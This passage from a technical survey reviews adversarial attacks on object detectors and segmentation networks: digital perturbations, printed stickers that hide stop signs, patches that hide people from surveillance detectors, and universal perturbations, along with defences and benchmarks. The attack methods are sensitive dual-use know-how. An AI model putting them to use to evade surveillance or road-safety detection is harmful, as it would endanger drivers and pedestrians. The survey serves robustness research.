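| Faster R-CNN with ZFNet | mAP | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 | mAP | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |
| Segmentation network with AlexNet | mIoU | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| Segmentation network with VGG-16 | mIoU | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |

ZFNet is a network similar to AlexNet. Shuffling keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern, so the pattern did the damage.

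Xie and colleagues thought detectors were harder to attack than segmentation networks because they have many more possible targets. Their step counts only partly support this. The attack took an average of 47 steps on a ZFNet detector and 32 on the AlexNet segmentation network, but with VGG-16 it took 41 for detection and 54 for segmentation.

Across the four detectors tested, the perturbations had a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.0015 to 0.0027 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness step out of 255. Rounding pixel values to whole brightness steps could therefore erase many of the changes, as with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

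### Transfer between detectors

Perturbations transferred well between detectors with the same architecture. Those computed on a ZFNet detector trained on the 2007 images lowered the mAP of another ZFNet detector, trained on both the 2007 and 2012 images, from 61.07 to 22.15. When two ZFNet detectors had no training images in common, perturbations computed on one still lowered the mAP of the other from 56.03 to 25.40.

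Transfer to other architectures was weak. The table gives mAP for four detectors. R-FCN is another two-stage detector, and here it uses ResNets.

| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 61.07 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet detector | 1.95 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG-16 detector | 58.58 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |
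| Both, added together | 2.13 | 4.28 | 63.93 | 67.25 |

The combined perturbation fooled both of its source networks almost as well as the separate ones did. Xie and colleagues infer that different architectures produce roughly perpendicular perturbations, so adding one hardly interferes with the other. The combination also reduced the accuracy of the two ResNet detectors, which weren't used to generate it, more than the separate perturbations did. Some of that gain may come from size, because the sum of two nearly perpendicular perturbations is larger than either. But size alone can't explain it, since a shuffled, equally large version of the sum lowered the ResNet-101 detector's mAP only to 77.71.

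Perturbations transferred better between networks that shared a backbone, the convolutional network that extracts the features, than between networks that shared a task. In a test on 687 images, a perturbation computed on a VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the mAP of a VGG-16 detector from 68.88 to 56.33, while one computed on a ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63.

### Making objects vanish, appear or change class

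DAG is designed to make the detector misclassify every proposal, whereas TOG (targeted objectness gradient), a family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, lets the attacker choose the kind of mistake. Each TOG attack applies the iterative FGSM update to the detector's full training loss, with ten steps of 0.008 and an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The attacks differ in which detections the attacker uses as the ground truth in the loss.

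- **Vanishing.** The attacker sets the correct answer to "no objects" and lowers the loss. Every $m_i$ is then 0, which removes the coordinate and class terms. All that remains is $\lambda_1 \sum_i \ell(0, C_i)$, so the attack pushes every objectness score towards 0.
- **Fabrication.** The attacker uses the detector's original output as the answer and raises the loss. Most candidate boxes are empty, and the term for empty boxes grows as their objectness scores rise. The detector reports a large number of false objects.
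- **Mislabelling.** The attacker keeps the original boxes, swaps their labels and lowers the loss. The class term pulls each box towards its new label, while the objectness and coordinate terms hold the box in place.

Chow and colleagues tried mislabelling with both the second most likely class and the least likely class as the new label. The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC and on COCO, a larger collection with 80 object classes.

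| Detector | Original images | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second most likely | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 |

The vanishing attack worked less well on SSD, perhaps because SSD has no separate objectness score to lower. The mAP figures show that all the attacks broke the detectors, but mAP is a poor measure of whether an attack caused the intended mistake. It falls both when the detector misses a stop sign and when it labels the sign an umbrella. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) therefore separates these targeted attacks from an untargeted one, which succeeds if it causes any incorrect detection.

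Chow and colleagues also built a universal vanishing perturbation for each detector from 12,800 training images. These perturbations lowered mAP on VOC to 14.16 for YOLOv3 and 46.17 for SSD512. Computing one for a smaller YOLOv3 model took eight hours, but applying it to a new image took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 0.37 seconds for an ordinary vanishing attack. They call this a black-box attack because applying a perturbation requires no gradients. But they computed each perturbation with the target detector's own gradients, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the attack would work for someone who has never had access to the model.

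### Can a printed sign fool a detector?

An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from a car can't edit the car's images. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that some printed adversarial images still fool a classifier, but they photographed the pages under much the same conditions each time. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the attack fails against a moving car because its distance and angle to the sign keep changing.

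They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, using FGSM, iterative FGSM and L-BFGS. The FGSM budget was 51 out of 255, which made the changes easy to see. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to several metres from a full-size sign. All figures are percentages, and the destruction rate is again the share of adversarial examples that stopped working in the photographs.

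| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 | – | – |
| FGSM | 57 | 29 | 78 | 82 |
| Iterative FGSM | 29 | 27 | 32 | 86 |
| L-BFGS | 34 | 33 | 51 | 93 |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but otherwise gave similar results for altered and unaltered prints. They concluded that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

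The results are weaker evidence than the title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left the attacks little room to show any effect. The attack also pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards the same tiny value, including box coordinates unrelated to stop signs, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that this wasted effort. Distance did not always help the detector. Using FGSM against a road-sign classifier produced coarser patterns, and YOLO detected 47% of the signs printed with them at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered signs.

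Most importantly, none of the three methods searches for a perturbation that works from several distances. Lu and colleagues raised the possibility that one exists but did not settle the question.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did try, though against classifiers. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), optimises one perturbation over many views of the same sign:

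$$\min_r \; \lambda \|M r\|_p + \text{NPS}(M r) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[ J(x_i + T_i(M r),\, t) \big]$$

The mask $M$ confines the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, such as a few rectangles that could pass for graffiti. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss for the target label $t$ over photographs $x_i$ taken from different distances and angles, and $T_i$ turns and resizes the perturbation to match each view. When a real stop sign had black and white stickers on it, one classifier gave the attackers' chosen label in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

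Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos of these altered signs. Both detectors found them about as well as ordinary stop signs. The classifiers had received images already cropped to the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies. YOLO also uses pixels outside the box. The researchers claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

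### How the dispute ended

Two months later, members of the same group did so themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) took frames from 12 videos of stop signs and looked for one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score in every frame. They changed each pixel by one brightness level at a time, following the sign of the averaged gradient, for hundreds or thousands of steps. They made three patterns, the third much more conspicuous than the others. The table compares how often Faster R-CNN found the signs.

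| Pattern | Pasted into video frames | Printed, on a real sign | Unaltered sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2 | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3 | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the most extreme one clearly worked in print. Stickers covering a small part of the sign mostly failed. Halving the image's resolution and then restoring it defeated faint perturbations made for a single image, but had little effect on the patterns made for many views. Lu and colleagues suggested that having to predict boxes gives detectors some natural protection.

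The RP2 group reported stickers that fooled YOLO in the same month, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), and published full results in 2018. Eykholt and colleagues replaced the classifier's loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLO's boxes:

$$J_d(x) = \max_{i} P_i(\text{stop sign})$$

If this maximum falls below the detection threshold, no box reports the sign. During optimisation, they also placed and rotated the sign at random in the scene. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels made the pattern smoother and therefore visible from further away. They filmed each altered sign while approaching it from 30 feet and counted the frames in which the detector missed it. They computed the patterns using only YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well the attack transfers.

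| Detector | Place | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

In an early test of attacks that create false detections rather than hide real objects, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO report nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames.

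These results disprove the general claim that a change of distance and angle protects a detector. It is less clear how far they undermine the argument about majority voting. The detector missed the sign in most frames outdoors, but a car's majority vote covers recent frames, not the whole approach. With the stickers, YOLO detected the sign very often as the camera came close and part of the sign left the picture. The tables also lack a figure for an unaltered sign on the same route, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reported that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks on driving systems harder but does not prevent them.

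The two groups' findings are compatible. Faint perturbations fail when the view changes, as Lu and colleagues found, but large visible patterns optimised over many views can still work. For these patterns, the attacker limits the area that changes, or makes the change look like graffiti, instead of applying the usual limit on how much each pixel changes.

### Patches that hide people

Designing a pattern for people is harder than designing one for stop signs, which all look alike, because people differ in clothing, size and pose. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) printed a square patch, about 40 centimetres across, that hides the person holding it from YOLO v2. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the current patch onto each person it found, and updated the patch with Adam to lower the detection scores that remained. They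 also randomly varied the patch's size, rotation, brightness and noise so that it would still work when printed and filmed.

The paper compared three quantities to minimise. The table shows the percentage of people that YOLO still detected, using a detection threshold chosen on the unaltered images.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58 |
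| Lowers objectness times the "person" score | 39.31 |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46 |

The first row is 100 because the researchers used YOLO's own detections as the correct answers. Lowering the class score tended to make YOLO label the person as another class, and one patch looked like a teddy bear. Lowering objectness avoided this problem because the patch was less specific to any one class.

These figures come from digitally pasted patches. Thys and colleagues tested the printed version only by filming people holding it, and found that it generally worked if held in the right place. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

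A patch can work without touching the object. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can be placed anywhere in the image and that lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%. This supports Lu and colleagues' point that pixels outside a box affect YOLO's predictions for that box, although they had considered this an obstacle for the attacker.

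Adversarial training helps detectors resist patch attacks. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on images with adversarial patches. With this training, the single-stage detector FCOS kept an average precision of 58.0% on pedestrian photographs under a patch attack like that of Thys and colleagues, 28.1 points higher than with ordinary L-infinity adversarial training. PBCAT also made DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, more robust.

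### Benchmarks and detection transformers

These physical results are hard to compare because each group used its own signs, cameras and roads. *PADetBench* (2024) noted that the field still lacked a rigorous, comprehensive benchmark for physical attacks on detectors, and set out to provide one. For digital attacks, the detection half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 detectors by the lowest mAP each one reaches under iterative FGSM and PGD with 20 steps.

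More accurate detectors were not reliably more robust. The paper describes the correlation between ordinary mAP and mAP under attack as weak in one place and absent in another. Larger models were moderately more robust. Detectors with transformer backbones were only marginally more robust than those with convolutional backbones such as ResNet.

Several DETR-type models, including DINO and DDQ-DETR, were among the more robust, but only with a large backbone. DETR predicts the whole set of objects at once. Its encoder uses attention, which lets each part of the image draw on information from other parts, and its decoder turns the result into a fixed number of predictions. The original design has neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression, so an attacker doesn't have to deal with suppressed boxes that could replace the detections the attack removes.

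The good scores of these models may partly reflect the choice of attacks. DetecBench uses the same general-purpose attacks on every detector, on the grounds that relative performance is what matters. But an attack that works better on one architecture than another can also distort a ranking, and DetecBench acknowledges that its attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection. It also names MM Grounding DINO among the models that did well under attack, but elsewhere says that it did not attack that model or Co-DETR because doing so required too much computation.

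*Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that most attack research has concerned convolutional detectors and that the resulting attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based ones. Its own attack computes an L-infinity perturbation that disrupts the encoder's attention directly, without using the detection loss. The poor transfer does not invalidate DetecBench's scores for DETR models, because DetecBench runs PGD on each model's own loss, which is a white-box attack and does not depend on transfer. Testing the same models with attacks on their attention would show whether they are as robust as the scores suggest.

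## 2017 to 2026: Attacks on semantic segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attacker may have to cause hundreds of thousands of errors to ruin the result for one photograph. Attacks designed for classifiers work on these networks with almost no changes, but they are weak tests of robustness. Several segmentation models that had seemed robust failed under attacks designed for segmentation.

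### One label per pixel

The loss $L$ is the average of the cross-entropy losses $\ell_i$ of all $N$ pixels. FGSM and iterative FGSM can attack a segmentation network by using this loss in place of the classifier's. Dividing by $N$ doesn't change either attack, because both use only the sign of the gradient.

Researchers score the result by pixel accuracy or by mIoU. A class's IoU is the number of pixels that the network correctly gives that class, divided by the number that have it in the prediction, the correct answer or both. Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and consider two attacks that each change ten labels:

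| Attack | Accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrian pixels become road | 90% | 90/100 | 0/10 | 45% |
| Ten road pixels become pedestrian | 90% | 80/90 | 10/20 | 69% |

Missing a small object barely changes pixel accuracy but sharply lowers mIoU. In practice, researchers sum the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, so mIoU is not an average over images.

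Most experiments use PASCAL VOC, with a background class added, or Cityscapes, which has 19 classes and consists of street scenes filmed from cars. ADE20K is harder, with 150 classes besides the background.

### Erasing pedestrians

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to hide every person in a street scene without changing the rest of the segmentation. They ran the network on the original image and edited the predicted label map, giving each "person" pixel the label of the nearest pixel that was not a person. They then used the edited map as the target for iterative FGSM, with a step size of one brightness level.

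The attack targeted FCN-8s, a fully convolutional network built on VGG-16, using Cityscapes scenes of 1,024 by 512 pixels. With an L-infinity budget of about 10 out of 255, it hid over 85% of person pixels and left over 97% of the background labels unchanged. When the researchers kept only the part of the perturbation that covered the people, it still hid most person pixels at larger budgets.

The same group then looked for one perturbation that would do this to any image. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, averaged the gradient over $m$ training images $x_k$, each with its own edited target $t_k$:

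$$v \leftarrow \text{Clip}_\epsilon\Big(v - \alpha\, \text{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(x_k + v,\, t_k)\Big)\Big)$$

A perturbation has as many values as the image, so it can easily overfit a small training set. To prevent this, "Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation" (2017) optimised a small tile and repeated it across the image. It also weighted the loss so that an attacker could balance hiding pedestrians against leaving the background's segmentation unchanged.

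The resulting patterns were barely perceptible, and removed pedestrians from the network's segmentation of images not used to compute the patterns. Another set of patterns made the network output nearly the same street scene whatever the image showed, which could hide a burglary from a fixed surveillance camera. Metzen and colleagues had not expected such patterns to exist, because neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping patches of the image, so an attacker cannot choose the perturbation for each pixel separately.

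They left physical versions to later work. A universal perturbation suits a physical attack better than one computed for each frame. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2019) cites an experiment in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera added the same perturbation to every picture the camera took.

### Architectures, scales and image processing

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) compared a wide range of networks, none of them adversarially trained, in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. The table gives the mIoU of some of these networks on PASCAL VOC at a budget of 8 out of 255. DeepLab v2 and PSPNet are convolutional networks that combine information from regions of several sizes. The last column gives results for iterative FGSM aimed at the least likely class.

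| Network | Original images | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, VGG | 68.7 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| FCN-8s, ResNet | 68.8 | 32.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepLab v2, VGG | 66.9 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet | 73.3 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet, three scales | 73.9 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| PSPNet, ResNet | 75.9 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 |

Replacing VGG with a ResNet made both FCN-8s and DeepLab v2 harder to attack. PSPNet was the most accurate on unaltered images but not the most robust, and under iterative FGSM it did about as badly as the VGG version of DeepLab. Network size did not predict robustness either. On Cityscapes, attacks often affected E-Net, which has 1.5 megabytes of weights, about as much as a network with 512.6 megabytes.

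Arnab and colleagues recommended the three-scale DeepLab v2 for safety-critical uses because of its "inherent robustness". This recommendation was too strong, because their iterative attacks took only ten steps at this budget. Later studies used attacks of 100 to 300 steps, under which ordinary segmentation networks retain almost none of their accuracy. The differences in the table probably reflect how quickly an attack works on each network more than whether it works.

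FGSM with a budget of 0.25 brightness levels lowered every network's mIoU by at least 9% of its original value. Rounding to whole brightness levels usually erases such a small change, so this attack works only when the unrounded values are fed directly into the network.

The three-scale network processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and takes the most confident answer for each pixel. A perturbation computed at one size had little effect at another. At a budget of 8, the full-size network kept all of its original mIoU on least-likely-class examples computed at half size, and the half-size network kept 96.9% on examples computed at full size. An attack that computed the gradient through all three sizes together was more effective, leaving the three-scale network with 21.5% of its mIoU, compared with 15.5% to 18.0% for the single-scale versions attacked directly.

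Randomly processing the image before passing it to the network gave a similar result. The table shows the mIoU of the three-scale DeepLab v2 under the least-likely-class attack, first when the attacker ignores the processing and then when the attacker averages the gradient over ten random versions of it.

| Processing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | – |
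| JPEG compression | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| Random colour changes | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| Random greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 |

JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so Arnab and colleagues computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This crude approximation was enough to remove most of the protection that compression had provided.

### When the pixels interact

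Some segmentation models add a conditional random field (CRF), which penalises giving two pixels different labels, most heavily when the pixels are close together and similar in colour. The usual approximation, mean-field inference, repeatedly updates each pixel's class probabilities using those of all the other pixels.

Classifier attacks need no new formula for models such as CRF-RNN, which do not predict each pixel's label independently. CRF-RNN adds mean-field updates to FCN-8s as extra layers. These updates are differentiable, so backpropagation can pass through them to the image, and the loss on the final probabilities is still a sum over pixels.

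CRF-RNN looked much more robust than FCN-8s to untargeted FGSM and iterative FGSM. Arnab and colleagues found that robustness rose with the model's confidence. The average probability of the top class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN-8s. Increasing the CRF's smoothing of the labels did not improve robustness, although adversarial perturbations resemble fine noise, which smoothing might be expected to counter.

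They concluded that the CRF was masking the gradient by making predictions very confident, much as defensive distillation does. FGSM ignores the overall size of the gradient, so the CRF probably weakens the attack through the sum over pixels. If most pixels contribute almost nothing to that sum, a few uncertain ones determine its direction.

Two further tests support the gradient masking explanation. FGSM examples computed on plain FCN-8s did more damage to CRF-RNN than examples computed on CRF-RNN itself. Attacks aimed at the least likely class, for which the loss is large and the gradient strong, affected the two models almost equally. Adding a CRF to DeepLab v2 produced the same pattern.

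The apparent robustness was therefore not real. Interaction between outputs does not by itself stop a gradient attack if the interaction is differentiable. The choice of words in a caption, however, is not differentiable.

### Houdini and the task measure

An attacker who raises the cross-entropy does not necessarily lower the IoU. The IoU itself has no useful gradient, because it counts labels, and a tiny change to the image usually changes none of them. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a loss that stays close to the task measure but can be differentiated. For an image $x$ with correct answer $y$ and predicted answer $\hat y$, it is

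$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[g(x, y) - g(x, \hat y) < \gamma\big] \cdot \ell_{\text{task}}(\hat y, y)$$

Here $g$ is the network's score for an answer, $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the task loss could be one minus the IoU. If the predicted answer has an IoU of 0.3 and scores 1 higher than the correct one, the probability is 0.84 and the Houdini loss is $0.84 \times 0.7 = 0.59$. The predicted answer always has the highest score, so the probability lies between 0.5 and 1, and the Houdini loss lies between half the task loss and the full task loss.

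The gradient with respect to the two scores is proportional to the task loss times $e^{-\delta^2/2}$, where $\delta$ is the gap between them. At a gap of 3, the exponential factor is only 0.011, so mistakes that the network already makes with confidence contribute little to the gradient. If the prediction is entirely correct, the task loss and the gradient are both zero. The attacker then targets another answer, such as the one with the second-highest score.

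In one demonstration, the Houdini attack made a segmentation network output the outline of a minion, a cartoon character, in place of a street scene. Cisse and colleagues report that Houdini succeeded more often than attacks on the usual training losses, and with fainter perturbations, in speech recognition, human pose estimation and segmentation. For pose estimation, its untargeted perturbations were about half as large as those from the training loss.

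### The pixels that are already wrong

An untargeted attack on a classifier can stop once the label is wrong. In segmentation, some pixels are misclassified long before others, and an attack that maximizes ordinary cross-entropy keeps increasing the loss on pixels that are already wrong. The derivative of a pixel's loss with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of that class, so the pixel's influence on the attack grows as $p_y$ falls.

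This problem is smaller for a targeted attack, because the slope of a pixel's loss shrinks as the pixel reaches its target label. But the gradients of different pixels can still point in opposite directions, so Metzen and colleagues dropped from the loss any pixel that the network already assigned its target label with more than 75% confidence. Dense Adversary Generation similarly dropped every pixel that the network already misclassified.

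Dropping wrong pixels completely has a drawback, because later steps may turn them right again. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, changed the weights gradually instead. With $P^T$ for the pixels that are still right and $P^F$ for those that are wrong, their loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N} \sum_{j \in P^T} \ell_j + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{k \in P^F} \ell_k, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

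At the first step, only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. By the last step, $\lambda$ is close to one half and all pixels have nearly equal weight, which stops misclassified pixels from becoming correctly classified again.

*CosPGD* (2023) makes the weight continuous. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With one correct class per pixel, this is

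$$w = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}$$

which is near 1 for a confidently correct pixel and near 0 for a confidently wrong one.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, used three losses. Masked cross-entropy sets the loss of every wrong pixel to zero. The Jensen–Shannon loss measures the distance between the predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct answer $e_y$, which puts probability 1 on the correct class:

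$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, $D$ has an upper limit, and its gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at one pixel and 0.01 at another. The table shows how these choices affect the size of the slope with respect to the correct class's logit, holding each weight fixed.

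| Loss | Pixel still right ($p_y = 0.9$) | Pixel already wrong ($p_y = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.034 | 0.023 |

Under plain cross-entropy, the pixel that is already misclassified has ten times the influence of the one the attacker still has to change. The Jensen–Shannon loss reverses this order and gives the most weight to pixels near the decision boundary, with a slope of 0.137 at $p_y = 0.5$.

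The third loss of Croce and colleagues targets mIoU. An attacker cannot optimise mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on the whole test set. However, the IoU of a class never exceeds the accuracy on that class. If the network correctly assigns $a$ pixels to the class, wrongly assigns $b$ to it and misses $d$ that belong to it, the IoU is $a/(a+b+d)$ and the accuracy is $a/(a+d)$. The attack therefore lowers the average accuracy over classes, by dividing each pixel's masked loss by the number of training pixels in its class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

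Their ensemble, SEA, runs PGD with an automatic step size for 300 steps on each of three losses. Each run spends 90 steps at twice the permitted budget and 90 at 1.5 times, then shrinks the perturbation to fit the budget for the last 120. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, it changes which result it uses for each image until no change lowers the score further.

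### Supposedly robust models under stronger attacks

Gu and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of PSPNet with a ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. DDC-AT is a 2021 defence that trains the network with extra branches. "SegPGD, 3 steps" means adversarial training with three steps of SegPGD. All figures are mIoU.

| Training | VOC, unaltered | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Cityscapes, unaltered | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
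|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.64 | 5.21 | 3.37 | 73.98 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| DDC-AT | 75.89 | 28.46 | 10.51 | 71.86 | 24.40 | 12.97 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.51 | 20.04 | 13.89 | 71.28 | 28.79 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.38 | 26.60 | 14.49 | 71.01 | 33.52 | 13.04 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 74.99 | 21.79 | 16.97 | 69.85 | 26.00 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.45 | 25.73 | 19.23 | 70.21 | 27.13 | 23.13 |

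Evaluations with ten steps of PGD greatly overstated the robustness of several models. On Cityscapes, the model trained with three PGD steps appeared more robust than the one trained with seven until the attack used more steps. Measured robustness also depended on the choice of attack. On VOC, for example, DDC-AT kept an mIoU of 67.76 under DeepFool. Training with SegPGD instead of PGD greatly helped the three-step Cityscapes model but made little difference with seven steps, so much of its benefit seems to come from strengthening short attacks.

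SEA lowered the scores further. The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU, separated by a slash. UPerNet is a segmentation architecture, used here with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional backbone.

| Model | Budget | Unaltered | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet with DDC-AT, VOC | 2/255 | 92.8 / 76.0 | 7.1 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 2.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| UPerNet, two-step training, ADE20K | 0.5/255 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 46.5 / 14.6 | 41.1 / 12.2 | 27.5 / 5.1 |
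| UPerNet, robust start, VOC | 8/255 | 92.7 / 75.9 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| UPerNet, robust start, VOC | 12/255 | 92.7 / 75.9 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

DDC-AT had essentially no robustness, even at a quarter of the perturbation budget that Gu and colleagues used. SEA has an advantage because it takes 900 steps in total and the other attacks take 300, but the extra computation doesn't explain the whole gap. At 12/255, a single 300-step run with masked cross-entropy reduced UPerNet's accuracy to 31.5%.

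*CosPGD* reports that its attack is significantly more effective than other common attacks on several pixel-wise tasks, but Croce and colleagues found it weaker than SegPGD on pixel accuracy in all 18 comparisons. This ranking may not be final, because they had to reimplement both attacks and tuned the step sizes on only two budgets.

To remedy failed adversarial training, Croce and colleagues used the "robust start" in the table. They initialized the segmentation network from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier instead of the usual normally trained one. After 50 epochs of training on VOC with two attack steps, UPerNet's pixel accuracy at 4/255 was 2.6% from an ordinary start and 86.7% from a robust one. The ordinary start needed 300 epochs to reach 86.5%. A PSPNet with a ResNet-50 also became robust, with 81.5% accuracy at 4/255 but only 12.9% at 12/255.

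These models are much more robust than their predecessors, but pixel accuracy overstates their robustness. On ADE20K at 4/255, UPerNet still labelled 55.5% of pixels correctly, but its mIoU was only 17.2%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that small objects are often easier to attack even when large ones are robust. It also found that most leading robust models are far more sensitive than earlier reports had indicated, and that different models are vulnerable to different attacks. SEA includes no gradient-free attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients.

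### Newer benchmarks and promptable models

The segmentation half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* runs PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on models for ADE20K, Cityscapes and VOC, under L-infinity and L2 budgets. It concludes that adversarial training helps but leaves a large gap in reliability. It does not run SEA, so its scores may be too high for the more robust models.

Researchers continue to change which pixels an attack favours. *TsallisPGD* (2026) proposes another adaptive weighting of the gradient. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), Song, Zhou and colleagues present an attack that starts with the pixels the network is least confident about and spreads to those it is more confident about. The attack uses the relations between neighbouring regions, which a plain sum over pixels ignores. They report that training on its examples makes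 models more robust.

Much recent work concerns the Segment Anything Model (SAM), whose image encoder is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) explains that a user gives SAM a prompt, such as a point or a box, and SAM returns a mask of the pixels that belong to the object there, without naming its class. An attacker can make the mask vanish but has no class label to change, and does not know which prompt the user will choose.

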